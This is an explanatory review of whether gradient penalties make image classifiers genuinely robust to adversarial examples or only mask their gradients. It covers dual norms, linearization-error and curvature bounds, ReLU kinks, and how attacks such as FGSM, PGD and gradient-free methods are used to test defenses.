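# Do gradient penalties make neural networks robust, or only flat at the training points?

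## What are gradient penalties, and what would count as real robustness?

Gradient penalties are terms added to a neural network's training objective that make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. The technique dates from 1991, when its inventors used it to improve character recognition. Researchers have since used it to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them.

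Researchers disagree about the method because a penalty flattens the network's loss at or very near the training images, while an attacker can move an image further away. Some report that the loss stays flat across the whole region an attacker can reach. Others suspect that it rises steeply a little further out, and that the defense looks good only because common attacks fail to find the higher loss.

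### The classifier and the perturbation ball

An image classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and returns a probability for each class. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so x has 3,072 numbers. The loss L(x) measures how wrong the output is, given the true label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. It is zero when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and 2.3 when all ten classes get the same probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the average loss small.

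*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an image that is close to x, under a stated distance measure, and that the classifier gets wrong. All images within a distance epsilon (ε) of x make up the perturbation ball. Most work on gradient penalties measures distance in the max-norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual sizes are ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Image files store brightness in 256 levels, so 8/255 allows every pixel to change by up to eight levels at once. The main alternative is the Euclidean or L2 norm, which limits the total length of the change, so a robustness figure means very little without its norm and ε.

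Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack, limited to a stated ball around each image. The measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack may fail to find a perturbation that causes an error. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

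### The penalty and its norm

The input gradient, written g(x) below, is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value, with the weights held fixed. (Ordinary training uses derivatives with respect to the weights instead.) If an attacker adds a small change v to the image, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its derivative. An attacker with a max-norm budget, who can change each pixel by at most ε, maximizes this sum by changing every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The predicted rise in loss is then ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives.

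This matters for images because thousands of small derivatives can add up to a large change in the loss. If each of the 3,072 derivatives has a magnitude of only 0.01, the predicted rise in the loss at ε = 8/255 is about 0.96, enough to cut the probability of the true class to under 40% of its former value.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, worked this out for norms in general. They start from the defender's ideal problem of choosing the weights that minimize the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation ball. That problem is usually too hard to solve, so they replace the loss with its first-order Taylor approximation at x. The approximation is linear in the perturbation, and its maximum over the ball is L(x) plus ε times the *dual norm* of the gradient. If the attacker's norm has exponent p, the dual norm has the exponent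 q for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. The L1 norm is dual to the max-norm, so a defender who expects max-norm attacks should penalize the L1 norm of the gradient. The L2 norm is its own dual. If the attacker is limited by the sum of all pixel changes, the best attack on the linear approximation changes only one pixel, and the matching penalty is on the largest derivative in absolute value.

The basic objective for each training image is then

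L(x) + λ · ‖g(x)‖

where the double bars stand for the chosen norm and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the derivation λ is simply ε, but in practice researchers tune it. Many of them also square the norm. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive the squared version by imagining an attacker who faces no hard limit and instead pays a cost that grows with the square of the distance. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used the squared L2 norm, and picked the λ that did best on a validation test while keeping at least 97% of the accuracy on unaltered images.

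The choice of norm for the gradient penalty can matter a good deal. Lyu and colleagues preferred the L2 version to the L1 version because L1 does not treat all directions alike. But by their own derivation, L1 is the better choice against max-norm attacks. On a CIFAR-10 image, the L1 norm of a gradient can be up to 55 times its L2 norm (the square root of 3,072), so a network with a small L2 gradient may still be vulnerable to a max-norm attack.

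Two related penalties, the Jacobian penalty and the curvature penalty, appear throughout the literature. A Jacobian penalty covers the derivatives of all the network's outputs with respect to the input, while a gradient penalty covers only the derivative of the loss. When the network already classifies an image with near certainty, the gradient of the loss is almost zero even if the outputs are sensitive to the input, so a gradient penalty has little effect. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* presents the Jacobian penalty as a way to widen the margins between classes. A curvature penalty discourages changes in the input gradient near a training point, which is meant to keep the loss flat, or at least its slope constant, for some distance around that point.

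### Attacks, and training on attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the worst-case calculation above turned into an attack. It computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and takes one full-size step:

x + ε · sign g(x)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A network close to the state of the art on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the images FGSM produced, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They took this as evidence that networks behave nearly linearly, since FGSM finds the worst point in the ball when the loss is exactly linear.

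When the loss bends, one big step can land in the wrong place. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α instead and recomputes the gradient at each new position x′:

x′ ← Π[ x′ + α · sign g(x′) ]

Π denotes projection back into the perturbation ball, which for the max-norm means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes FGSM and PGD as a weaker and a stronger attempt to find the highest loss in the ball. Athalye and colleagues ran their gradient-based attacks until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations.

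Gradient-free attacks use only the model's outputs. SPSA estimates a slope by comparing the outputs for randomly shifted copies of the image, while Square tries random block-shaped changes and keeps those that help. An attacker who has the gradient should do better, so *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) infers that something is wrong with the gradients if a gradient-free attack beats PGD. A transfer attack also avoids using the target's gradients. The attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it with FGSM or PGD, and tries the resulting images on the real target, which often misclassifies them too. AutoAttack, today's standard test, combines gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the particular defense.

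Adversarial training, the main alternative to gradient penalties, perturbs each batch of images with FGSM or PGD and updates the weights on the perturbed images. The two methods are closely related. To a first approximation, the loss at an FGSM image equals L(x) + ε · ‖g(x)‖₁, so training on FGSM images is equivalent to training with an L1 gradient penalty at λ = ε as long as the loss is linear. They differ by the linearization error, which is the gap between the actual loss at the perturbed image and the value predicted from the clean gradient. PGD training does not assume that the loss is linear. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (8/255, rounded), it kept 47% accuracy.

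### Robust, masked or merely weak

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists some ways a gradient can become useless to an attacker, such as being too small, pointing in the wrong direction or being too noisy. A defender can cause this unintentionally. Ross and Doshi-Velez found an example when they tested defensive distillation, a defense that trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one. On two of their three datasets, the distilled networks' gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. FGSM therefore returned the image unchanged, and the network classified it correctly. The apparent robustness disappeared when the perturbation came from a different model.

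Now take a network trained with a gradient penalty that gets 85% of clean test images right, and consider what its loss may do inside the ball. (The percentages here are invented for illustration.)

The network may be **robust**, meaning that for most test images the loss stays low enough across the whole ball for the true class to keep the highest probability. A cross-entropy below 0.69 everywhere in the ball would guarantee this, since the true class would then have more than half of the probability. If PGD lowers a robust network's accuracy to 50%, for example, the strongest attacks anyone can devise lower it by only a few more points. Flatness alone is not enough, because a network whose loss is flat but high is consistently wrong or undecided.

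The network's gradients may be **masked**, meaning that the loss rises enough to cause misclassification somewhere in the ball, but the gradients do not lead there. Accuracy under PGD is the same 50%. A gradient-free or adaptive attack then lowers it to 5%, which shows that PGD had missed adversarial examples that were there.

The penalty may instead be **weak**. In that case, the loss rises, PGD can follow the gradients to the rise, and accuracy under PGD is only 5%. The penalty has done little for robustness at this ε.

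Gradient masking means that gradient-based attacks miss adversarial examples that exist, so a network that falls to ordinary PGD shows no sign of it. People often mistake a weak penalty for a masked one because both networks score low under strong attack. A weak penalty may only need a larger λ or a better-matched norm, while masking casts doubt on every number that the same attack has produced for that defense.

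When FGSM fails but PGD succeeds, it is less clear whether the network is masking its gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* counts this as a sign of masking too, because the gradient at the clean image did not provide a useful attack direction. That seems fair, provided one specifies which attack the masking defeats. Otherwise the claim is hard to assess, because a network can mask its gradients from a one-step attack but not from a multi-step one.

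### From character recognition to suspicion

In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) wanted a network that did better on new characters, not one that resisted an attacker. They reasoned that small changes in the input should cause small changes in the output. They called their method double backpropagation. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and a second computes the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights, which is needed for training.

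Researchers returned to gradient penalties soon after the discovery of adversarial examples, at first using approximations. In 2014 Gu and Rigazio penalized the Jacobian layer by layer because, according to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), early researchers had trouble computing the derivative of the full penalty. Lyu and colleagues gave the min-max derivation a year later. They believed theirs was the first general method for penalizing the input gradient of the loss in complex models, but Drucker and Le Cun had penalized it 24 years earlier. Ross and Doshi-Velez credited that older work and tested double backpropagation itself as a defense, mostly against FGSM and its variants, on three datasets of small images of digits and letters.

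By then the approach already had a poor reputation. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) argued that defenses which make a model robust only in a very small neighborhood of the training data merely mask its gradients. In one experiment, they trained networks against FGSM attacks at two strengths and then attacked them at ε = 0.4. After training at ε = 0.15, direct FGSM attacks fooled the network 43% of the time, while images transferred from a substitute fooled it 71% of the time. The attacker with less access did better, as one would expect if the gradients were masked. After training at ε = 0.3, the pattern reversed, with direct attacks succeeding 30% of the time and transferred ones 10%. This reversal is more informative than the success rates themselves, which are a harsh measure because the attacks went well beyond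 either training radius. The paper concluded that defenses should aim for robustness to larger, finite perturbations.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) explicitly describes gradient penalties as gradient masking. It says the term applies because such defenses minimize gradients during training, and it gives Gu and Rigazio's Jacobian penalty as an example. This makes a gradient penalty a form of masking more or less by definition, which prejudges whether it makes a network robust. Both masked and robust networks would have a small gradient at x. The argument also depends on the loss still rising nearby, and the supporting experiments tested distillation and FGSM training, not gradient penalties.

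The results of Ross and Doshi-Velez don't fit well with the claim that penalties only mask gradients. If that were true, images transferred from other models should have fooled the penalized networks, and white-box attacks, which use the network's own gradients, should have failed. They found nearly the opposite. The penalized networks resisted transferred images but "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". This looks much more like the result of a weak penalty than of masked gradients. It is not strong evidence of robustness either, because the transferred images came from simple FGSM-type attacks, and Ross and Doshi-Velez had chosen λ by its performance on transferred FGSM images.

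A study by Athalye and colleagues made suspicion the default. They examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, and found that seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of masking that results from the design of the defense. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. None of the nine was a gradient penalty. The broken defenses used techniques such as non-differentiable preprocessing, randomness at test time and very deep chains of computation, so the case against gradient penalties rested on the failure of other kinds of defense, though suspicion was reasonable given that record. Finlay and Oberman, who set out to rehabilitate gradient penalties a year later, wrote that researchers now viewed any defense based on small gradients with "a healthy dose of skepticism". They accepted the burden of proof and held that a new penalty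 must be tested against gradient-free attacks and, where possible, supported by a mathematical bound on how far the loss can rise.

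## Can a model be flat at a data point and still be easy to fool nearby?

A model can be flat at a data point and still be easy to fool nearby, because the gradient describes the loss only at that point. Even if the gradient at an image is small, the loss may be much higher elsewhere in the perturbation ball. How much higher depends on the linearization error, and Finlay and Oberman derived a bound with separate terms for the gradient and this error.

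### A bound with three parts

Take an image x and a perturbation v of size at most ε. The loss at the perturbed image equals the linear prediction plus the error of that prediction:

L(x + v) = L(x) + v · g(x) + [ L(x + v) − L(x) − v · g(x) ]

The term v · g(x), the rise that the gradient predicts, cannot exceed ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The expression in square brackets is the linearization error for this particular v. Let ω(ε) be the largest value it takes over all images and all perturbations of size up to ε. Replacing both terms by their maxima gives

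L(x + v) ≤ L(x) + ε · ‖g(x)‖∗ + ω(ε)

where the asterisk marks the dual norm. Now choose a threshold L₀ such that the classifier is right whenever the loss is below it. For cross-entropy, 0.693 will do. If the right-hand side is below L₀, no perturbation in the ball can cause an error, whatever the attack.

The bound therefore guarantees robustness when the clean loss is well below the threshold, the gradient is small and ω(ε) is small. Ordinary training lowers the clean loss, and a gradient penalty lowers the gradient. Neither objective contains ω(ε), but it may still fall as a side effect. Finlay and Oberman report in the 2021 version of their paper that it fell with both of their ways of computing the penalty, but much further with one than the other.

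These conditions are sufficient for robustness but not necessary, because the bound adds up worst cases that need not occur together. It also uses the largest linearization error found around any image for every image. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by proving a similar bound for one image at a time. Its measure, γ(ε, x), is the largest absolute linearization error in the ball around x. Because the error is absolute, the measure also counts points where the loss is lower than the gradient predicts, which are harmless.

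Qin and colleagues also found a one-way relation between the gradient and the linearization error. For cross-entropy, and as long as a certain quadratic model of the loss is accurate, the change in loss that the gradient predicts is at most

√( 2γ / p )

where p is the probability of the true class. With γ = 0.02 and p = 0.9, that is 0.21. The reason is that cross-entropy bends as the network's raw class scores, the *logits*, change. If the loss stays nearly straight across the whole ball, the logits cannot be changing much, and so the slope must be modest too. A small gradient at x puts no such limit on γ.

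Finlay and Oberman also give a cruder bound that doesn't use ω. If K is the largest gradient norm over all inputs, the nearest adversarial example is at least (L₀ − L(x)) / K away. A gradient penalty would directly raise this bound if it lowered the gradient everywhere, but training evaluates the penalty only at the training images. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, they measured an average gradient norm of 3.05 and a maximum of 122. The bound based on K guaranteed an average Euclidean distance of 0.006 to the nearest adversarial example, while their attacks needed 0.12. The bound with ω guaranteed a distance of zero on this network.

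### Smaller gradients, same decisions

The easiest way to shrink a gradient is to rescale the output. A network turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, and one can first divide all the logits by a positive number T, the *temperature*. This does not change which class has the highest score, so the network makes the same decision on every image, clean or attacked, at every temperature.

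In an example with two classes, the true class's logit is 4 higher than the other class's at the clean image. In the worst direction, this lead shrinks by 100 per unit of distance, so the nearest error is 0.04 away. The loss is the one Finlay and Oberman use in their analysis, which is the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the true class. It is negative when the classifier is right, so the threshold L₀ is zero.

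| Temperature | Loss at the clean image | Gradient norm at the clean image | Linearization error at distance 0.04 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.00 | below 10⁻¹³ | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 1 | −0.96 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 100 | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Raising the temperature to 100 makes the gradient seven times smaller, but it also brings the loss to within 0.02 of the threshold. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 keeps the loss far from the threshold and nearly eliminates the gradient. The loss is then flat at the image and rises almost vertically at a distance of 0.04, so the linearization error accounts for the whole rise. A gradient-based attack on this loss has almost no gradient to follow, even though the adversarial example is still in the same place.

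Finlay and Oberman use temperature to explain why defensive distillation masks gradients. They write that their lower bound on the adversarial distance approaches zero at both temperature extremes. This is correct at low temperatures, because K grows without limit. At high temperatures, however, the distance to the threshold and the gradient shrink in proportion, so their ratio in the example approaches 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, which is the true distance. This does not affect the practical conclusion that changing the temperature adds no robustness.

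### A ramp next to the data point

Temperature changes only how the output is scaled. The next example concerns the shape of the loss itself. Suppose a two-class network's loss near some image depends on two pixels, whose changes are v₁ and v₂:

L = 0.1 + v₁ + 50 · max(0, v₂ − 0.01)

The attacker may change each pixel by up to ε = 0.03. The loss rises gently with the first pixel. It does not depend on the second pixel until that pixel has changed by 0.01, and then it rises steeply. With two classes, the network makes an error exactly when the loss exceeds 0.693.

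At the clean image the loss is 0.1, so the true class has a probability of about 90%. The gradient there is (1, 0), with an L1 norm of 1, so the linear approximation predicts a worst loss in the ball of 0.1 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.13. FGSM raises the first pixel by 0.03 and leaves the second unchanged, because the sign of zero is zero. This brings the loss to exactly 0.13. PGD started at the clean image does the same in smaller steps. The gradient is (1, 0) at every step, because PGD never leaves the line v₂ = 0.

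The true maximum is at the corner where both pixels have risen by 0.03. The loss there is 0.1 + 0.03 + 50 × 0.02 = 1.13, and the probability of the true class has dropped to 32%. Of the 1.03 rise in loss, the gradient accounts for 0.03 and the linearization error for 1.00.

Suppose a gradient penalty works perfectly and removes the slope in v₁. The loss that FGSM reaches falls from 0.13 to 0.10, and the true maximum falls from 1.13 to 1.10. The penalty at the clean image is the same whether the ramp's slope is 5 or 500, so its derivative with respect to that slope is zero, and it does not push training to flatten the ramp.

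The example doesn't depend on the zero in the gradient being exact. If the loss had a tiny downward slope in v₂, say −0.001, FGSM and PGD would both lower the second pixel and move away from the ramp. With a tiny upward slope, they would both move into the corner and find the maximum. The slope at the clean image is unrelated to the ramp, so the attacks succeed only by luck.

PGD is more likely to reach the corner if it starts at a random point in the ball. When that point is drawn uniformly, v₂ lies between −0.03 and 0.03 and exceeds 0.01 one time in three. When it does, the gradient is (1, 50), so PGD climbs to the corner. With ten independent restarts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.98.

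These odds depend on the ramp lying along a single pixel. Suppose instead that the ramp follows a pattern spread over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and begins once the average change in the pattern's direction exceeds a third of ε. An attacker who knows the pattern can reach an average of ε. For a random start, the individual changes nearly cancel, and the average has a standard deviation of about 0.01ε. The ramp then begins 32 standard deviations from the mean, and no realistic number of restarts will land on it.

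In the two-pixel case, none of the bounds certifies the image at ε = 0.03, which is correct because the nearest error is 0.021 away. The largest gradient in the ball is (1, 50), with an L1 norm of 51, so the bound based on K guarantees that there is no error within 0.593 / 51 = 0.012. For this image γ is 1.00, and the per-image bound gives a worst loss of 1.13, which is exact. Finlay and Oberman's ω is larger because it also covers images at the foot of the ramp, where the linearization error reaches 50 × 0.03 = 1.5. Their bound on the worst loss is therefore at least 1.63.

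Real networks can be this non-linear. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples made with only one or two steps of PGD. At ε = 8/255, γ was on the order of 10, many times the cross-entropy at which errors become possible. The networks classified 84% of clean images correctly but none under the strongest attack. When they used four or more steps in training, γ fell to the order of 0.1, and accuracy under the same attack was about 46%.

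### What curvature does to the distance

A loss can also rise by bending steadily, without any sudden ramp. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, analyze this case. They assume that the loss near x is quadratic:

L(x + r) = L(x) + g · r + ½ rᵀHr

H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Let ν be its largest eigenvalue, which is the strongest upward curvature in any direction, and let u be the direction in which it occurs. Let c be the distance in loss between the clean image and the error threshold. Theorem 1 concerns r*, the shortest perturbation in the Euclidean norm that reaches the threshold, and bounds its length from below when ν is positive:

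‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖ / ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1 )

At a distance α from x, the loss has risen by at most ‖g‖α + ½να², which is the rise if the steepest slope and the strongest curvature pointed the same way. No perturbation can reach the threshold before this quantity equals c, so solving the quadratic equation for α gives the formula for the lower bound. The upper bound comes from moving along u, where the same equation applies with ‖g‖ replaced by |g · u|, the size of the gradient's component in that direction.

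With c = 1, the lower bound takes these values:

| Curvature ν | Gradient norm 1 | Gradient norm 0.1 | Gradient norm 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 10.000 | no limit |
| 10 | 0.358 | 0.437 | 0.447 |
| 100 | 0.132 | 0.140 | 0.141 |

If the loss does not curve, cutting the gradient tenfold raises the guaranteed distance from 1 to 10. At a curvature of 100, the same cut raises it only from 0.132 to 0.140, and removing the gradient altogether adds another 0.001. Cutting the curvature from 100 to 10 while leaving the gradient at 1 raises the distance from 0.132 to 0.358. A gradient penalty therefore helps a lot when the loss is nearly straight but very little when it is strongly curved, with the transition at a curvature ν of roughly ‖g‖² / 2c.

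The upper bound is largest when the gradient has no component along u, where it equals √(2c/ν), or 0.141 at a curvature of 100. If the loss is quadratic, reducing the gradient cannot push the nearest adversarial example beyond that distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a simplified lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³, which is easier to read but much weaker. At a gradient norm of 1 and a curvature of 100, it equals −199.

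Finlay and Oberman's argument for the squared penalty has the same limitation. They imagine an attacker who chooses a perturbation v to maximize the loss minus ‖v‖²/2δ, so a larger δ discourages large perturbations less. They show that the penalized loss is an upper bound on what this attacker can achieve when λ = δ / (1 − δC), where C is the maximum curvature over all inputs. The derivation requires δ to be smaller than 1/C. If the curvature exceeds 1/δ, the loss can grow faster than the subtracted term, and the argument for the penalty no longer holds.

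The gap between the upper and lower bounds depends on the angle between the gradient and u, and the bounds coincide when these two directions align. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this angle on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Its cosine averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with roughly 0.02 for two random directions. The gradient therefore aligns with high curvature much more than chance would suggest. But a cosine of 0.43 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees, so an ordinary network can also have considerable curvature in directions the gradient does not indicate.

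They also attacked both networks at ε = 4/255. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. The fine-tuned network's accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. These results qualify the older idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The slope alone is enough to fool the ordinary network on most images, as FGSM shows. But more than a third of its correct answers survive FGSM's single large step and not PGD's many small ones, which would not happen if the loss were linear across the ball. An undefended network therefore has both too large a gradient and too large a linearization error.

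Theorem 1 depends on the quadratic assumption, and its prediction is far off for the two-pixel ramp. All second derivatives at the clean image are zero, so ν = 0 and the predicted distance to the nearest error is c/‖g‖ = 0.593. The actual Euclidean distance is 0.022, less than a twentieth of that. Small curvature at x implies robustness only if it is representative of the curvature throughout the ball.

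### Why second derivatives miss the kinks

The ramp is an extreme case, but its shape comes from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block of image classifiers. A ReLU computes max(0, z) from its input z, so it leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. While the same units in a network stay active, every remaining operation is linear, and so the logits are a linear function of the pixels (plus a constant). Their slope stays the same until the image changes enough to switch a unit on or off, at which point the slope jumps.

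The pixel space of such a network therefore divides into regions. The logits have a constant slope inside each region and kinks at the boundaries, so their second derivatives are exactly zero inside a region and do not exist at a boundary. Because the boundaries have no volume, a randomly chosen image lies on one with probability zero, and the second derivatives are said to be zero *almost everywhere*. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) gives ResNet101, a widely used image network, as an example. It adds that smooth activation functions are the norm in modern architectures, so the problem in its pure form occurs mainly in ReLU networks.

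In a piecewise linear network, the second derivative is zero inside every region, whether the network has one region or a million with very different slopes. A zero second derivative is therefore not evidence that the network is close to linear. The slope changes only at the boundaries between regions, and the second derivative inside a region doesn't show how close the nearest boundary is or how much the slope will change there.

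The loss is not quite as simple as the logits, because the softmax and the logarithm add some curvature of their own. Qin and colleagues give this part as

Jᵀ ( diag(p) − ppᵀ ) J

where J is the Jacobian of the logits and p is the vector of class probabilities. With two classes, the middle factor comes down to p(1 − p), with p now the probability of the true class. That is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so for a confident network little of it is left. More importantly, the formula uses only probabilities and first derivatives at x. A curvature penalty that computed exact second derivatives of a ReLU network would penalize this term and nothing else.

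Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, argue that the second derivative of a ReLU is better understood as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike at the kink. The spike's total area is 1, which equals the jump in slope, from 0 to 1, as the unit switches on. Standard software discards the spike and uses zero everywhere, including at the kink. Dauphin and colleagues study derivatives with respect to the weights, but the same term is missing when training differentiates an input penalty, because that calculation also uses the second derivative of each activation.

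Smoothing the kink spreads the spike out, so it can be detected from farther away. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) replaces each ReLU with softplus, (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)), to measure the curvature of a trained network. A larger β makes the bend sharper. If the ramp in the two-pixel example uses softplus with β = 100, the bend is about as wide as the distance from the clean image to the foot of the ramp. The slope in v₂ at the clean image is then 13 instead of 0, so FGSM goes to the right corner and a gradient penalty acts to flatten the ramp. With β = 1,000 the slope is 0.002. FGSM can still use its sign, but the slope is so small that the penalty has almost no effect.

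Smoothing at β = 100 also raises the clean loss from 0.10 to 0.26, and results for a smoothed network don't automatically apply to the original. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) shows, for derivatives with respect to the weights, that an arbitrarily small step across a kink can change the gradient by a fixed amount, so no finite limit on curvature can hold there. The same reasoning applies to pixels, and it rules out the finite C that Finlay and Oberman's argument for the squared penalty requires.

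### Looking a finite distance away

The alternative to a derivative at x is a comparison between x and a second point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate curvature in a direction z from the change in the gradient over a step of length h:

Hz ≈ ( g(x + hz) − g(x) ) / h

As h goes to zero, this finite difference becomes the ordinary second derivative, which misses the jump in slope where a unit switches on or off. With a finite h, the difference includes that jump if it falls between the two points. h is deliberately kept finite on the grounds that changes over a larger neighborhood matter more to an attacker than the curvature at the exact point. *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation* (2019) uses the same construction to define a Hessian for networks that have no useful one, by dividing the change in slope by the length of the step.

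In the two-pixel example, a step of 0.005 along v₂ stops short of the ramp, so the estimated curvature is zero. A step of 0.03 goes past the start of the ramp. The gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1, 50), and the estimate is 50 / 0.03, or about 1,700. This estimate shows that the slope changes somewhere within the step. It does not measure the curvature at the clean image, which is zero, and it would be different for another step length.

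A finite difference reaches further than a derivative only along the line it follows. Computing the change in every direction would be too expensive, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues step in the direction of the gradient's sign when they use this quantity as a penalty. Finlay and Oberman use the gradient or its sign to choose the step for their finite-difference version of the gradient penalty, which compares the loss at two points:

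( ( L(x + hd) − L(x) ) / h )²

Here d is the direction of the step. In the two-pixel example, both methods would step along (1, 0) and detect no problem, however large h was. The measured cosines suggest that the problem is usually less severe in real networks, but they are averages, so they don't rule out a single direction that an attacker could exploit.

Finlay and Oberman infer that minimizing the finite-difference penalty also implicitly minimizes ω(h), because the error of the finite difference is at most ω(h)/h. This upper bound doesn't support the inference. A large ω permits a large error along d but does not require one, so a small difference along d is compatible with a large ω in some other direction. The penalty may well reduce ω in practice, but the evidence for that is experimental.

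### Estimating the linearization error

No one can compute ω(ε) itself exactly except for the simplest networks, so Finlay and Oberman estimate it from samples. They record the largest linearization error in each of many batches of images and perturbations, then fit a generalized extreme value distribution, a standard model of maxima, to these errors. They took the technique from CLEVER, a robustness score that estimates the steepest slope near an image by sampling gradient norms around it.

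*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and gives a counterexample in which an ordinary, vulnerable network is preceded by a staircase function that rounds each pixel to one of 255 steps. The rounding barely alters the image, but it makes the gradient zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore samples only zeros and rates the network as highly robust. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that sampling many perturbed images probably gets around masking confined to the immediate neighborhood of a data point, but accepts that non-differentiable layers like this one need separate treatment.

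The staircase should affect an estimate of ω much less. The linearization error depends on losses as well as gradients, so if the gradient is zero and the loss still changes, the whole change counts as error. A steep rise in a direction that is seldom sampled is a greater danger, for the same reason that random restarts miss a ramp spread over thousands of pixels. Finlay and Oberman's estimate was too low for one CIFAR-10 network, trained with a squared L1 penalty at λ = 0.1. The estimated bound implied errors on at most 19.4% of images at ε = 2/255, but their attacks caused errors on 24.9%. They acknowledge that the bound fails on some images because ω is hard to estimate accurately, and describe the bound as a heuristic measure of robustness.

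## How can a test tell real robustness from hidden gradients?

Researchers can expose hidden gradients by attacking the network with methods that do not use the gradients ordinary PGD relies on, then checking whether these attacks find many adversarial examples that PGD missed. Any single test can miss hidden gradients, so researchers combine several. If the network's accuracy is about the same under every attack, real robustness is more plausible, though no set of attacks can prove it.

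### Giving PGD a fair chance

An attack may fail because it stopped too early. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend doubling the number of PGD steps. If the attack then finds more errors, it had not converged. They write that gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at ε = 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though some defenses have needed a million. They also advise trying different step sizes and starting from random points in the ball. They report that ten or more starting points work well.

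An attack's step size, number of steps and number of restarts can decide the result. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a defense that combines several networks trained to give diverse predictions. The defense's designers had used 10 PGD steps and reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Running the attack three times on each image lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, described below, found errors on the remaining images.

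Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this defense's training objective that would encourage gradient masking. Most of the apparent robustness came from a badly tuned attack, so a large drop under a stronger attack is not by itself a sign of masking. PGD can also converge without finding the highest loss in the ball. In the two-pixel example in the previous section, PGD converges to the wrong corner when it starts at the clean image, however many steps it takes.

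### When the loss function hides the gradient

PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the gradient of that loss vanishes when a network is very confident. If p and z are the probability and logit of the true class, and pᵢ and zᵢ are those of each wrong class, the input gradient is

g(x) = −(1 − p) · ∇z + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

where ∇ denotes the derivatives with respect to the pixels. As p approaches 1, every pᵢ approaches 0, and so every term is multiplied by a number close to zero.

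A tiny gradient does not weaken PGD in the max-norm, because the attack uses only the sign of each derivative. But derivatives that the computer rounds to exactly zero give the attack no direction, as happened with defensive distillation. Tramèr and colleagues found a defense whose largest logit was typically near 0 and whose other logits were near −200. The other classes then have probabilities of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero because its smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

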